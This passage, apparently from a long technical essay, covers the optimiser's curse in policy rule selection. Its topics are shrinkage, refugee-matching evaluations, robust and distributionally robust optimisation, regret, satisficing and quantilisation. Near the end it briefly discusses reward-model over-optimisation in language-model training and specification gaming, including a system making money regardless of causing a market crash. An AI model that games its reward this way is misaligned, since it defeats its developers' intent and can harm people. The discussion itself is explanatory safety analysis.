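### When a second sample repeats the mistake

Separate samples remove the bias only if each estimate is right on average. Bastani and colleagues show that many published evaluations don't meet this condition. Of the 53 papers they criticised for evaluating decisions with a predictive model, 35 used the same model used to choose them. Only four papers trained the evaluation model on separate data, and none gave a confidence interval that accounted for the optimisation.

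Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which even unlimited data wouldn't help. A rule's strictness runs from 0 to 1, and its benefit rises steadily to 1 at a strictness of 0.99, then drops to 0 at full strictness. A straight line through the origin explains about 96% of the variation and is accurate at almost every level of strictness. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser chooses full strictness, where the line predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the true benefit is zero. A second sample would produce the same line and the same prediction.

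In their other example, the model has the right form. Refugees can go to city A or city B, and education helps them equally in both, so moving people around gains nothing. In the past, officials sent nearly everyone to B, so the data can't show whether education helps everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which keeps a model's coefficients small, splits the effect of education evenly between a coefficient for both cities and a coefficient for B alone. The model therefore predicts that education matters only half as much in A as in B, and that people with little education would do better in A. A model trained on a second sample makes the same error, so it seems to confirm a gain that doesn't exist.

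The wider litter duty won for a similar reason. Shrinkage had lowered the poorly measured estimate of the time it takes, which raised its score. If the city repeats the same small survey and shrinks the results towards zero again, the new score will also be too high. Shrinking one component of a score can create unusually high estimates, whereas shrinking the finished scores towards a sensible prior lowers them.

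The refugee simulation tests this on a realistic scale. Bastani and colleagues trained three types of model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used each to assign another 1,000 to 43 locations. A person's chance of getting a job was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Because each location had a fixed number of places, every assignment gave the same expected employment, yet all three types of model predicted gains. The spurious gain of around 60% came from boosted decision trees, the method used in the best-known refugee study.

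They then retrained the models on resampled versions of the data and used the retrained models to evaluate the assignments. The bias was as large as before for LASSO, which sets many coefficients to zero, and smaller but still considerable for boosted trees. For a type of random forest, the bias mostly disappeared, though not in other versions of the simulation.

Inverse probability weighting avoids the model. It counts only the people whom officials sent where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. The resulting estimate is right on average if placement was random with known probabilities. But with 43 locations, few people match, and in the simulation the estimates were too noisy to be useful.

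*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) applied such methods to real American data, including the data from the 2018 study that the simulation imitates. The table gives the estimated employment gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Actual employment was about 34% in both datasets.

| Evaluation method | Data from the 2018 study | Arrivals in 2016, newer models |
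|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Weighted matching cases | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Predictions corrected with matching cases | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues find no evidence that the original gains came from the winner's curse. One explanation they suggest is that their models pulled predictions towards the average and so underestimated how good the best matches were. The estimates support their conclusion, but the intervals are wide enough to include gains half as large as the model predicted. Both papers can be right, because a method that can produce false gains may not produce them in every case.

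A city that surveys people about every rule is in a better position than either team. The average of a fair sample is right on average for each rule, so fresh judgements remove the bias. The bias can return if the city surveys people about only some of the rules and uses a model to predict the other scores. The solver would then tend to select unusual rules whose scores the model overestimates, and a second model of the same type would probably overestimate them too. Before enacting a rule with a predicted score, the city should survey people about it.

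### When a correction is not worth making

Shrinkage can't change the choice if all the scores are equally noisy, share a prior and compete for a fixed number of places, so a city that doesn't need a forecast can skip it. Very precise scores don't need correcting either. For example, permitting divorce scored 0.25 in the Czech Republic, with a standard error of at most 0.024. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 0.1, shrinkage would lower that score by less than 0.002.

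Hull and Kolesár also advise against shrinkage when the question is about one particular teacher or about how much teachers vary. Similarly, if a city decided in advance to study only one duty, the optimiser's curse would not affect its estimate, though outside knowledge could still make the estimate more precise.

Correcting a forecast can also make it less useful. Berman and colleagues consider a company that will replace its current version only if the new one is clearly better. Removing the bias from an estimate usually increases its variance, sometimes so much that the company can no longer tell whether to switch. A council comparing a new rule with an existing one could fail to adopt a good rule for the same reason.

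Money for evaluating the chosen duty may be better spent on collecting more judgements before the choice. Suppose the city in the litter example can afford 27 people beyond its original nine. If they evaluate the chosen duty afterwards, the average disappointment disappears, but the average regret stays at 0.075. If they join the original panel instead, the average disappointment falls from 0.14 to about 0.04, and the average regret falls to 0.027. The forecast would still be slightly too high, but residents would get the wrong duty 9% of the time instead of 25%.

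## Choosing rules that hold up under the worst plausible errors

Robust optimisation needs only a limit on how large the errors could plausibly be, whereas shrinkage requires an estimate of how large they typically are. The policy maker states the limit, and the solver looks for the rule set that scores best when the errors do as much damage as the limit allows. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Soyster, which other researchers mostly ignored until the late 1990s.

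### The best worst case

The range of input values that the choice must withstand is the uncertainty set, *U*. For a value score, *U* could contain every list of judgements in which each judgement lies within 0.2 of its estimate. The solver then faces a max-min problem:

maximise over allowed rule sets *x* the minimum over judgements *a* in *U* of score(*x*, *a*).

The inner step finds the most damaging judgements for a given rule set, and the outer step picks the set that does best under its own most damaging judgements.

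In the litter example, the duty to clean up litter in one's way scores 0.3. An error of 0.2 in one of its two civility judgements can lower that score by 0.2, and the same error in one of its two timeliness judgements can lower it by 0.1. If all four judgements err by 0.2 in the harmful direction, the score falls by 0.6, to −0.3. With the same size of error, the score for the duty to clean up all litter in sight falls from 0 to −0.4, and the score for the permission to kick litter aside falls from −1 to −1.2. These two scores fall less because some of the judgements behind them are already at the end of the scale. An empty rule set scores 0 whatever the judgements are, so the robust choice is to enact no rules.

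Part of this pessimism comes from a combination of judgements that Serramia and colleagues rule out. In the worst case above, cleaning gets two positive judgements for civility, 0.6 for performing it and 0.2 for skipping it. If the uncertainty set excludes such pairs, the judgement on skipping can't rise above 0. The narrow duty's worst score is then −0.1, so the city would still enact nothing, but by a small margin.

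When every judgement can be wrong at once, the linear promotion function limits the loss in a duty's or a ban's score to the largest error multiplied by the sum of the value weights. A permission's score can lose up to *d* times as much. If no two rules in a set depend on the same judgements, the solver can subtract each rule's largest loss from its score and run the ordinary integer programme.

That sum can be very large. With ten ranked values, the doubling weights add up to 1,023, so errors of 0.2 on each value could lower a duty's score by about 205. A duty that fully promotes the third value and affects no other scores 128, so the robust programme would reject it. That rejection would be justified only if people had overlooked a slight harm to each of the nine other values and also overrated the benefit to the third.

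### Limiting how many judgements are wrong

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced a milder version in the early 2000s. Their budget, Γ, limits how many inputs can be wrong at once. If Γ is 0, the solver treats every estimate as exact, and if Γ equals the number of inputs, the result is the full worst case.

With one error allowed, the narrow litter duty loses at most 0.2 and still scores at least 0.1, so the solver chooses it. With two errors allowed, its worst score is −0.1, and the robust choice is again to enact nothing.

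The worst case for a rule set now depends on which Γ judgements would do the most harm, and that depends on which rules are in the set. Linear programming duality turns this inner problem into ordinary constraints. Let *d*ⱼ be the most that an error in judgement *j* can take from the score of the rule that uses it. The robust programme is then

maximise Σᵢ score(*i*) × *x*ᵢ − Γ*z* − Σⱼ *q*ⱼ

subject to

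- *z* + *q*ⱼ ≥ *d*ⱼ × *x*ᵢ for every judgement *j*, where *i* is the rule that uses it
- *z* ≥ 0 and every *q*ⱼ ≥ 0
- the earlier constraints on conflicting and redundant rules

The variable *z* is a fixed amount of loss counted for each allowed error, and *q*ⱼ covers any loss beyond *z* that an error in judgement *j* could cause. For the narrow duty with Γ = 1, the total is smallest when *z* = 0.2 and every *q*ⱼ is 0, which gives the loss of 0.2 found above. A list with 400 judgements needs only 401 extra variables, and the problem remains linear, so the same solvers can handle it.

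The budget applies to the whole rule set, so a rule that would fail alone can be acceptable in a package. Suppose the city adds the ban on kicking litter aside to its list. The ban scores 1 and can lose at most 0.4. The table compares enacting the ban alone with enacting it together with the narrow duty.

| Errors allowed in the whole set | Worst score, ban and duty | Worst score, ban alone | Robust choice |
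|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Both |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | Both |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Both |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Both |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Ban alone |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Ban alone |

The duty fails on its own once two judgements can be wrong. If the ban is also included, the duty still passes when three can be wrong, because some of those errors would reduce the ban's value anyway.

### Why selected errors exceed the budget

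A budget well below the total number of judgements looks safe if errors are independent and as likely to help as to harm. Under those conditions, a rule set chosen in advance does worse than the budgeted worst case with probability at most e^(−Γ²/2*n*), where Γ is the budget and *n* is the number of judgements. With 400 judgements, a budget of 49 errors keeps this probability below 5%.

That reasoning fails when the solver chooses the rules using the same estimates. Suppose a hundred rules are worthless and don't interact, and each estimate is off by exactly 0.2, equally likely to be too high or too low. According to the formula, a budget of 25 errors should be enough for 95% confidence. The solver selects the 50 or so rules estimated at 0.2, which total about 10, subtracts 5 for the budgeted errors, and reports a minimum value of about 5. The true total is zero. Every selected rule is overestimated,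 so the budget would have to cover about 50 errors.

The optimiser's curse therefore affects robust choices too. Protecting against every error avoids the false promise in this example, because each chosen rule's worst case is then 0. A smaller budget is safe only if the policy maker has reason to think that the remaining errors are unrelated to the choice, for example because new people judged the rules.

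### The Czech rules under pressure

The same analysis works with weights as well as judgements in the Czech recommendations, where permitting adoption by same-sex couples scored 0.07 and permitting divorce scored 0.25. The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, for the permission's score to reach zero.

| Input that changes | Adoption | Divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on religion | From 0.22 to 0.57 | No weight is enough |
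| Judgement of religious people | From −0.09 to −0.43 | Impossible on this scale |
| Judgement of everyone else | From 0.12 to 0.03 | From 0.32 to 0 |
| Both judgements together | Down by 0.07 | Down by 0.25 |

The adoption rule can withstand a large error in the weight, but it is sensitive to small errors in the judgements. If both judgements could also be 0.05 too high, the rule would reverse at a weight of 0.33. An uncertainty set that covers only one input at a time can therefore make a recommendation look much safer than it is.

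Now suppose both judgements are off by 0.08, the size of the hypothetical bias from people wanting to appear tolerant. Both rules then have negative worst scores, −0.01 for the permission and −0.15 for the prohibition, so the max-min solution includes neither. But couples can adopt only if the law provides for it, so in practice leaving out both rules would have the same effect as the prohibition, which has the lowest worst score.

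The programme treats inaction as safe because an empty set always scores 0. The policy maker can correct this by requiring one rule from the pair, with the constraint *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1. The solver will then always pick the rule with the higher ordinary score, which here is the permission. This is because the two rules are mirror images, so equal errors in both directions lower their worst scores by the same amount. Robustness therefore changes only what the country promises, not which rule it chooses.

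### When the unknown is a distribution

So far, the uncertain quantity has been a list of numbers. Distributionally robust optimisation treats the distribution of judgements in the population as unknown. The survey provides an empirical distribution, which is the share of respondents who gave each answer, and the policy maker surrounds it with an ambiguity set of other distributions that might be the true one. The problem becomes

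maximise over allowed rule sets *x* the minimum over distributions *P* in the ambiguity set of E_P[score of *x*],

where E_P is the average over people drawn from *P*.

In early work, researchers built ambiguity sets from moments such as the mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible ones. The sets can also add no protection here, because under the linear promotion function the value score is linear in the judgements, so its average depends only on the average judgements. If the ambiguity set fixes those averages, every distribution in it gives the same average score.

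More recent ambiguity sets contain all distributions within some distance of the empirical one. With the Wasserstein distance, this depends on how far answers have to move. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, give the general definition:

W_p(*P*, *Q*) = (min over π of E_π[‖*X* − *Y*‖^*p*])^(1/*p*).

Here π is any way of pairing answers *X* from *P* with answers *Y* from *Q*. With *p* = 1, the distance is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other. A ball of radius δ contains every distribution within distance δ of its center.

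For the Czech adoption rule, the worst average in such a ball is 0.07 − δ, so the rule reverses at a radius of 0.07. One step on the five-point survey scale is worth 0.5, so this would happen if 14% of respondents were really one step less favourable than they said. It would also happen if 3.5% strongly disagreed but claimed to strongly agree in order to please the interviewer. This distance has the advantage that people can judge whether such errors are plausible.

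Relative entropy, also known as the KL divergence, instead depends on how surprising the sample would be. If *P̂* is the empirical distribution and *P* is a candidate for the true one, it is

I(*P̂*, *P*) = Σ over answers *k* of *P̂*(*k*) × log(*P̂*(*k*) / *P*(*k*)).

The ambiguity set contains every *P* for which this is at most *r*. Relative entropy ignores how far apart the answers are. If mild agreement and strong disagreement were equally common, moving 5% of people from strong agreement to either would give the same relative entropy, although the move to strong disagreement is four times as large in Wasserstein distance.

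The order of the two distributions matters because relative entropy isn't symmetric. Suppose nine people all judge a rule at 1, and *r* is a third. With the empirical distribution first, the ball includes populations in which as few as 72% agree with them. If the other 28% would say −1, the average is 0.43. With the order reversed, the ball excludes every answer that nobody in the sample gave, so the worst average is still 1, and a city using this version would take the agreement of nine people as proof that the whole population agrees.

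### Limiting the chance of disappointment

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) considers the empirical distribution first. It defines out-of-sample disappointment as the probability that the chosen option turns out worse than predicted. When a plain average is used to predict the value of an option fixed in advance, this probability is about one half, however large the sample. It is close to one when the solver uses plain averages to pick a set from the hundred worthless rules.

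Their main theorem concerns methods that make this chance fall at least as fast as e^(−*rT*) as the sample size *T* grows, whatever the true distribution. For each option, the least pessimistic of these methods predicts the worst average under any distribution within relative entropy *r* of the data. It then chooses the option with the best prediction. This method is the least pessimistic for every possible data set, not only on average.

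The guarantee holds because the prediction is the worst average over the ball, which can't exceed the true average if the true distribution lies inside the ball. Disappointment therefore requires a sample more than *r* away from the true distribution, and Sanov's theorem shows that the probability of such a sample falls at the stated rate. This argument covers every rule set at once, so the guarantee still holds when the solver chooses the rule set. For the other half of the theorem, suppose a method predicted a higher value than this for some possible sample. That prediction would be too high under some distribution within *r* of the sample, and under that distribution similar samples would occur too often to meet the required rate.

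The theorem requires the samples to be independent draws from one distribution with finitely many possible answers. The set of decisions must be compact, which any finite list of rule sets is, and the loss from a decision must vary continuously with the decision. The competing methods must also respond continuously to the data. Convexity makes the problem easier to compute, but the guarantee doesn't require it. *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn, 2021) extends the result to some kinds of data in which successive observations depend on each other.

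When *r* is small, the prediction is roughly

average score − √(2*r*) × standard deviation of people's scores.

The Czech survey had 1,735 respondents, so setting e^(−*rT*) to 5% gives an *r* of 0.0017. If we treat the respondents as one sample and use the largest possible standard deviation, 1, the deduction is about 0.06. After the deduction, the adoption permission's score is still positive, at about 0.01.

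This 5% is only a guide for large samples. Van Parys and colleagues also prove a bound that holds at every sample size, (*T* + 1)^*d* × e^(−*rT*), where *d* is now the number of possible answers. With five answers, (*T* + 1)^*d* is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Bringing the bound down to 5% requires an *r* of 0.023, which means a deduction of up to 0.22, far more than the permission's whole score. The score after the deduction would stay positive only if people's scores had a standard deviation below about 0.33, so at least about half of Czechs would have to be neutral. For comparison, an ordinary one-sided margin of error for a rule chosen in advance is at most 0.04.

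The bound gets worse with more questions because each possible combination of answers counts separately. A hundred five-point questions have 5¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than any survey could cover. For long lists of rules, the guarantee is therefore a reason to prefer one form of caution over another, but it doesn't provide a usable probability.

The deduction also favours rules that people agree on. Suppose √(2*r*) is 0.1, and one rule has an average score of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.9, while another averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their predictions are 0.26 and 0.28, so the less popular but less divisive rule ranks higher.

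For a set of rules, the spread that matters is the spread in people's total scores, so rules that please different people partly offset each other. Suppose two rules each average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and √(2*r*) is 0.06. Each rule alone has a prediction of −0.004, so the solver rejects it. If people's opinions of the two rules are unrelated, the pair has a prediction of about 0.02, and the solver accepts both. If the same people like both rules, the solver rejects the pair too. This penalty for division between residents comes from a formula about sampling error. Nobody decided that division should count against a rule, though a council might welcome the effect as a form of compromise.

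### A safe promise and a good choice

A guarantee against disappointment is weak evidence that the chosen rules are good. Sutter and colleagues note that shifting every predicted cost by a constant leaves the decision unchanged. If a city subtracted 100 from the predicted value of every rule set, it would hardly ever be disappointed, but it would still choose the same rules.

*Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) uses simulated taxi rides to show the difference between a safe forecast and an accurate one. In the experiment, a company assigns drivers to riders without knowing which routes the drivers prefer. The method learns the whole distribution of preferences from past choices, then picks the assignment that does best in the worst 5% of simulated cases. The paper measures post-decision surprise as the squared gap between the predicted and true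 average cost, so good and bad surprises count equally.

Their method reduced surprise by a factor of 2.4 to 114, depending on the amount and quality of the data, compared with a method that used the true average preferences but ignored their spread. Taking square roots gives a factor of about 1.5 to 11 for the gap itself. Other cautious methods sometimes produced large surprises but rarely disappointments, which means their forecasts tended to be too pessimistic.

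*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) presents the most general challenge to robust methods. It shows that, under suitable smoothness conditions, no other way of using the same data gives better regret to first order than empirical optimisation, which picks whatever does best on the data. This result covers distributionally robust, regularised and Bayesian methods. The comparison uses second-order stochastic dominance, so empirical optimisation does at least as well both on average and for someone who especially dislikes the risk of large regret.

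Both this result and that of Van Parys and colleagues, who call distributionally robust optimisation optimal, can be right because they use different criteria. Van Parys and colleagues look for the least pessimistic prediction of a decision's value that the actual result rarely falls below, while Lam looks at the quality of the decision. A policy maker might reasonably use the plain solver to choose the rules and a robust calculation to decide what result to tell the council to expect.

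Lam's result doesn't settle the question for rule selection, because the chosen set doesn't vary smoothly with the data. First-order comparisons also describe large samples, where almost any method would choose a clearly best rule set. Caution can help a great deal when samples are small. The result also assumes that the data come from the distribution the rules will face. If the survey reached the wrong people or the rules will apply to a different population, protecting against other distributions could still improve the choice.

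### How much caution is too much

The simulation by Gupta and colleagues, with 14 options worth 1 and 86 worth −1, shows the benefit and the drawback of caution. When options are free-standing, a robust solver subtracts a margin from each estimate and keeps the options whose estimates are still positive. The table gives the average results, calculated with normally distributed noise.

| Margin subtracted from each estimate | Promised total | True total |
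|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.82 (one standard deviation) | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| 1.63 (two standard deviations) | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The best margin more than doubles the true total compared with using no margin. A margin of two standard deviations, which many analysts would consider sensible, eliminates that gain because the solver then excludes about 11 of the 14 good options along with nearly all the harmful ones. With this larger margin, the predicted total does not exceed the true total on average.

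To know that 0.60 is about right, a policy maker must know how common good options are, which is the information a prior would contain. Robust optimisation therefore doesn't spare them much the same question they would face in choosing a prior. The litter example is just as sensitive to the size of error allowed for. An error of 0.2 was one standard deviation of the noise for a panel of nine, and normal noise exceeds one standard deviation about a third of the time. With one error allowed, the duty is still chosen for errors of up to 0.3, but it would be rejected at the more conventional allowance of 0.4, or two standard deviations.

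Robust methods can also give up large gains to avoid small losses. Fiechtner and Blanchet illustrate this with a newspaper seller who buys copies for 0.1, sells them for 2 and must order before knowing demand, which averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Unsold copies cost little compared with missed sales, so the seller should order generously. With a sample of 1,000, empirical optimisation gives an order of 116.60 copies, while the distributionally robust method, using a ball of radius 10, gives 111.54. The larger order earns more under most of the normal distributions in the ball, and where the smaller order is better, its advantage is much smaller.

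Many people dislike unknown odds. In the Ellsberg paradox, they prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over one with an unknown mix, and Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence of the same preference in insurance, finance and other settings. This may justify some caution on behalf of residents who share the preference, but it doesn't justify assuming that the odds are known when there is no rule, since the city may know just as little about what happens if it does nothing.

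### Minimising the worst regret

A different criterion compares each choice with what would have been best. Fiechtner and Blanchet study the version in which the comparison is with the best single decision under each distribution:

worst regret of *x* = max over *P* in the ambiguity set of (the best average score under *P* − the average score of *x* under *P*).

They call this ex-ante regret. Ex-post regret instead compares the chosen decision with the best decision for each separate outcome. If the outcomes were survey answers, that would mean comparing the city's rules with a personal rule set for every resident, which no city could enact.

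The litter choice changes under the regret criterion. The table again assumes every judgement can be off by 0.2 and, for simplicity, ignores the ban on two positive judgements.

| Choice | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean litter in the way | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Clean all litter in sight | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| May kick litter aside | −1.2 | −0.6 | 2.1 |
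| Enact nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Enacting nothing is no longer safe, because the city might be passing up a duty worth 0.9. The narrow duty has the smallest worst-case regret, which occurs if it is worth −0.3 and the wide duty would have been worth 0.4.

For a free-standing rule, minimising the worst regret means enacting it whenever the midpoint of its range of possible scores is above zero. If the range extends equally far above and below the original estimate, the midpoint is that estimate, and the criterion gives the same choice as the plain solver. This removes the bias towards inaction but also the protection. With the hundred worthless rules, the regret criterion would enact every rule with a positive estimate, as before. The criterion changes the choice mainly when a rule could turn out much worse than its estimate but only slightly better, or the other way round.

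Fiechtner and Blanchet find similar agreement in their more general setting. If the loss is smooth and empirical optimisation has a single best decision, the regret version moves away from that decision much more slowly than ordinary distributionally robust optimisation as the radius grows. For strictly convex quadratic losses, with a Wasserstein order *p* of at least 2, the regret version gives the same decision as empirical optimisation at any radius. They conclude that their method isn't a general replacement for empirical optimisation, since in these cases a decision maker can keep the empirical choice.

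The methods can differ when losses have kinks or the radius is large, but the worst regret is then hard to compute. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that computing it is NP-hard even for piecewise linear losses, for which the ordinary robust problem remains manageable. They offer an approximation that can be solved efficiently and was close to the exact answer in their tests.

Some critics object that a regret criterion can lead to bolder choices as uncertainty grows. Fiechtner and Blanchet accept this when there is more to gain than to lose, as with the newspaper seller. They also discuss an alternative, Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization, which avoids fixing the size of the uncertainty set. The goal is to keep a decision's worst case close to the best achievable worst case at every size. For the litter duty, with judgement errors of any size up to 0.2, the largest gap between the two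 is 0.3 whether the city enacts the duty or enacts nothing. Allowing for larger errors would favour enacting nothing, so the city still has to set an upper limit.

Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, reduces excessive caution by using beliefs about how good the best option could be. For example, a shop's manager may have chosen its products for years. The parent company can't be sure which selection is best, but it may doubt that any would earn much more than the best one so far. Sturt removes from the uncertainty set every case in which some option would do much better than the best so far, then shows how each option's guarantee changes with the assumed limit on the best possible result. These "nominal curves" let the decision maker compare options without choosing one limit.

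This can help with a forced choice between permitting and prohibiting something, where each rule's score is the negative of the other's. Suppose the permission's score could lie between −0.5 and 0.7, so the prohibition's lies between −0.7 and 0.5. The permission has the better worst case, −0.5. If the council believes that neither rule could be worth more than 0.1, then neither can be worth less than −0.1. This raises the guaranteed minimum score from −0.5 to −0.1 without any new data.

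It wouldn't help with the litter rules. Sturt proves that, when finding the worst case is a convex problem, the largest possible improvement is the gap between the max-min value and the value when the worst case is fixed before the rules are chosen. Both values are 0 for the litter rules, because the city can enact nothing and every candidate might be worthless, so the city's best guarantee would still be 0 however confident it was that no litter rule could achieve much.

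### A robust answer to the wrong question

All these methods start from the recorded answers and account for how far the truth might be from them. They don't test whether the questions measure the right thing, so a recommendation can be very robust even when it is based on a badly chosen question.

Albania's prohibition of justified divorce is an example, since it may well have come from how the method converted the answers. It scored 0.29, and would still score at least 0.09 if both judgements could be wrong by 0.2. No change in the weights could reverse it, because the judgements for both values were negative. With the same 5% setting as in the Czech example, the distributionally robust method would predict a score of about 0.22. The Albanian prohibition is more secure than the Czech permission for adoption by all of these tests.

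In such a case, the disappointment guarantee would still hold, but for the wrong quantity. In the Czech survey, it limits the chance of overstating how people rate same-sex couples *as parents*. The distribution of opinions on adoption could be any distance from the distribution of those ratings. With a hundred times as many respondents, the deduction would be a tenth as large, but the ball would only shrink toward the average answer to the parenting question.

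A policy maker who doubts the survey question can widen the uncertainty set to include other readings of it. For Albania, the set could include formulas that place the line between permission and prohibition anywhere from 1 to 5.5 on the ten-point scale. The average answer of 4.2 supports permission under some of these formulas and prohibition under others, so neither rule has a positive worst score. This result correctly shows that the data don't settle the issue, but it doesn't show which formula is right, and the policy maker gets it only if somebody has already noticed the problem.

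Asking some of the respondents both questions would help more. If 200 Czechs rated same-sex couples as parents and also judged whether the law should let them adopt, the average difference between their two answers would estimate the mismatch. If those differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.035. The policy maker could then correct the score instead of guessing how wide a margin to leave around it.

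## Optimising less and keeping a default

A city can also leave the scores as they are and change how it uses them. It might settle for a rule set with less than the highest total score, or keep its existing rules unless the case for changing them is strong. All of these safeguards sacrifice some value when the scores are accurate.

### Accepting a rule set that is good enough

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a requirement instead of looking for the best one. Herbert Simon coined the term in 1955, as Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin recount in *When and how to satisfice* (2017). They complain that many theories of satisficing leave basic questions open, such as when people should satisfice.

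In *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, Langendorf and Burgess (2025) partly answer how high to set the bar. They model a search with limited time and prove that the best bar is finite but higher than the average reward on offer. However, their searcher responds to the actual reward, while a city sees only an estimate of it.

The info-gap method that Ben-Haim proposes is a form of satisficing that allows for errors. The policy maker sets a minimum value and picks the option that would still reach it under the largest errors:

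robustness = (estimated total − required total) / (sum of the error scales).

A rule's error scale is the most its score can fall per unit of error. Its robustness is zero if its estimate is below the requirement. This method chooses the rule that tolerates the largest errors while still meeting a required value, whereas worst-case choice takes the size of the errors as given and picks the rule with the highest worst-case value.

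In the litter example, the ban on kicking litter aside scores 1. If every judgement can be off by *h*, the ban's score can fall by at most 2*h*, because its timeliness judgements can't get any worse. The narrow duty to clean up scores 0.3, and its score can fall by at most 3*h* if we again ignore the rule against two positive judgements. The robustness is therefore (1 − required total) / 2 for the ban alone and (1.3 − required total) / 5 for the two rules together.

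| Required total | Largest tolerable error, ban alone | Largest tolerable error, ban and duty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.02 |

A city should enact only the ban if it needs less than 0.8, and both rules if it needs more. Adding up the error scales assumes that all the errors do harm at once. If they are independent and partly cancel, the ban alone is safer only for requirements below about 0.28.

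Ben-Haim also shows when the most robust option is most likely to meet the requirement. For example, this holds for single options if their true values are normally distributed around their estimates and the error scales are proportional to the standard deviations. To find that option, the policy maker then needs to know only how noisy the estimates are relative to one another.

However, true values aren't centred on the raw estimates once we take a prior into account. In the earlier example, the ban on feeding pigeons had a noisy estimate of 0.5, and the ban on night-time drilling had a more precise estimate of 0.4. By the robustness formula, the pigeon ban is the better choice for any requirement above 0.33. With the prior used in that example, it is the better choice only above 0.55, where neither ban has more than about a 6% chance of meeting the requirement.

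### The satisficer's curse

Marks (2013) points out in *The Satisficer's Curse* that people overvalue the options they choose, on average, even when they only require an option's estimated value to exceed a threshold instead of seeking the highest estimate. Marks considers the satisficer's curse more general than the winner's curse and the optimiser's curse.

Suppose that all the candidate rules have a true value of zero and that their estimates have independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. A city examines the rules one at a time and accepts the first with an estimate above σ. On average, it examines about six rules and accepts one whose estimate is 1.53σ too high. Picking the rule with the highest estimate out of ten leads to almost the same average overestimate, 1.54σ. If the city instead accepts the first estimate above zero, the average overestimate is 0.80σ, and with a threshold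 of 2σ it is 2.37σ.

A lower bar therefore reduces disappointment, but it usually reduces true value as well, because a high estimate usually reflects some real value. Satisficing saves the work of studying more rules, but the city should still shrink an estimate before comparing it with the bar.

### Penalties for changing the rules

Developers of language models often limit optimisation by penalising departures from the starting model. As Khalaf and colleagues write it, the aim is to maximise

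average predicted reward − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the starting model.

A small λ keeps the trained model close to the original. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on reward models, argues for staying close because errors among the highest-reward responses cause most of the harm. Results can therefore look acceptable near the starting model and collapse further away.

The equivalent for rules is to maximise the value score after subtracting *c* for each rule the city adds or repeals. This is easy to do in the integer programme by subtracting *c* from each new rule's score and adding *c* to each existing rule's score. A free-standing new rule then needs an estimate above *c* to be added, and an existing rule stays unless its estimate is below −*c*.

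If the city starts with no rules, the penalty works like the margin that a robust solver subtracts from each estimate. In the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, a penalty of 0.6 therefore more than doubles the true total. But with twelve measurements per option instead of three, the same penalty lowers the true total from 13.3 to 11.7, because it now mostly keeps out good options. A penalty chosen for a small survey should shrink when the survey grows.

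Even with a penalty, optimisation can leave things worse than the default. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable responses although the reward seems to predict acceptability. To see how this can happen, suppose that half of a model's responses are acceptable and all of these have a reward of 1. Of the unacceptable ones, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 5, so their average is 0.5. The solution to the penalised problem multiplies each response's probability by e^(λ × reward) and rescales. With λ at 0.1, the acceptable share rises slightly, to 51%. With λ at 1, it falls to 15%, because the few unacceptable responses with a reward of 5 become much more probable.

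The analogy also has a weak point. A reward model is usually most accurate near the starting model, since its training data often come from there. A city may know its existing rules better than untried ones, but a survey that covers all of them in the same way won't reflect that. The penalty would then protect old rules, including harmful ones, just because they are old.

### Choosing at random from the top

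Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit, called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of options that people trust, ranks the options by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

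A quantiliser makes no option more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. So if the hidden harm from an option drawn at random from that distribution averages *k*, the hidden harm from the quantiliser's choice averages at most *k*/*q* (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*).

For example, suppose that 200 similar cities have litter codes and the council draws one code at random from the 20 highest-scoring. If one of the 200 codes does serious harm that the survey doesn't measure, an exact optimiser could pick it with certainty, but the council has at most a 5% chance of picking it. If unmeasured harm averages 0.02 across all the codes, the expected unmeasured harm from the council's choice is at most 0.2.

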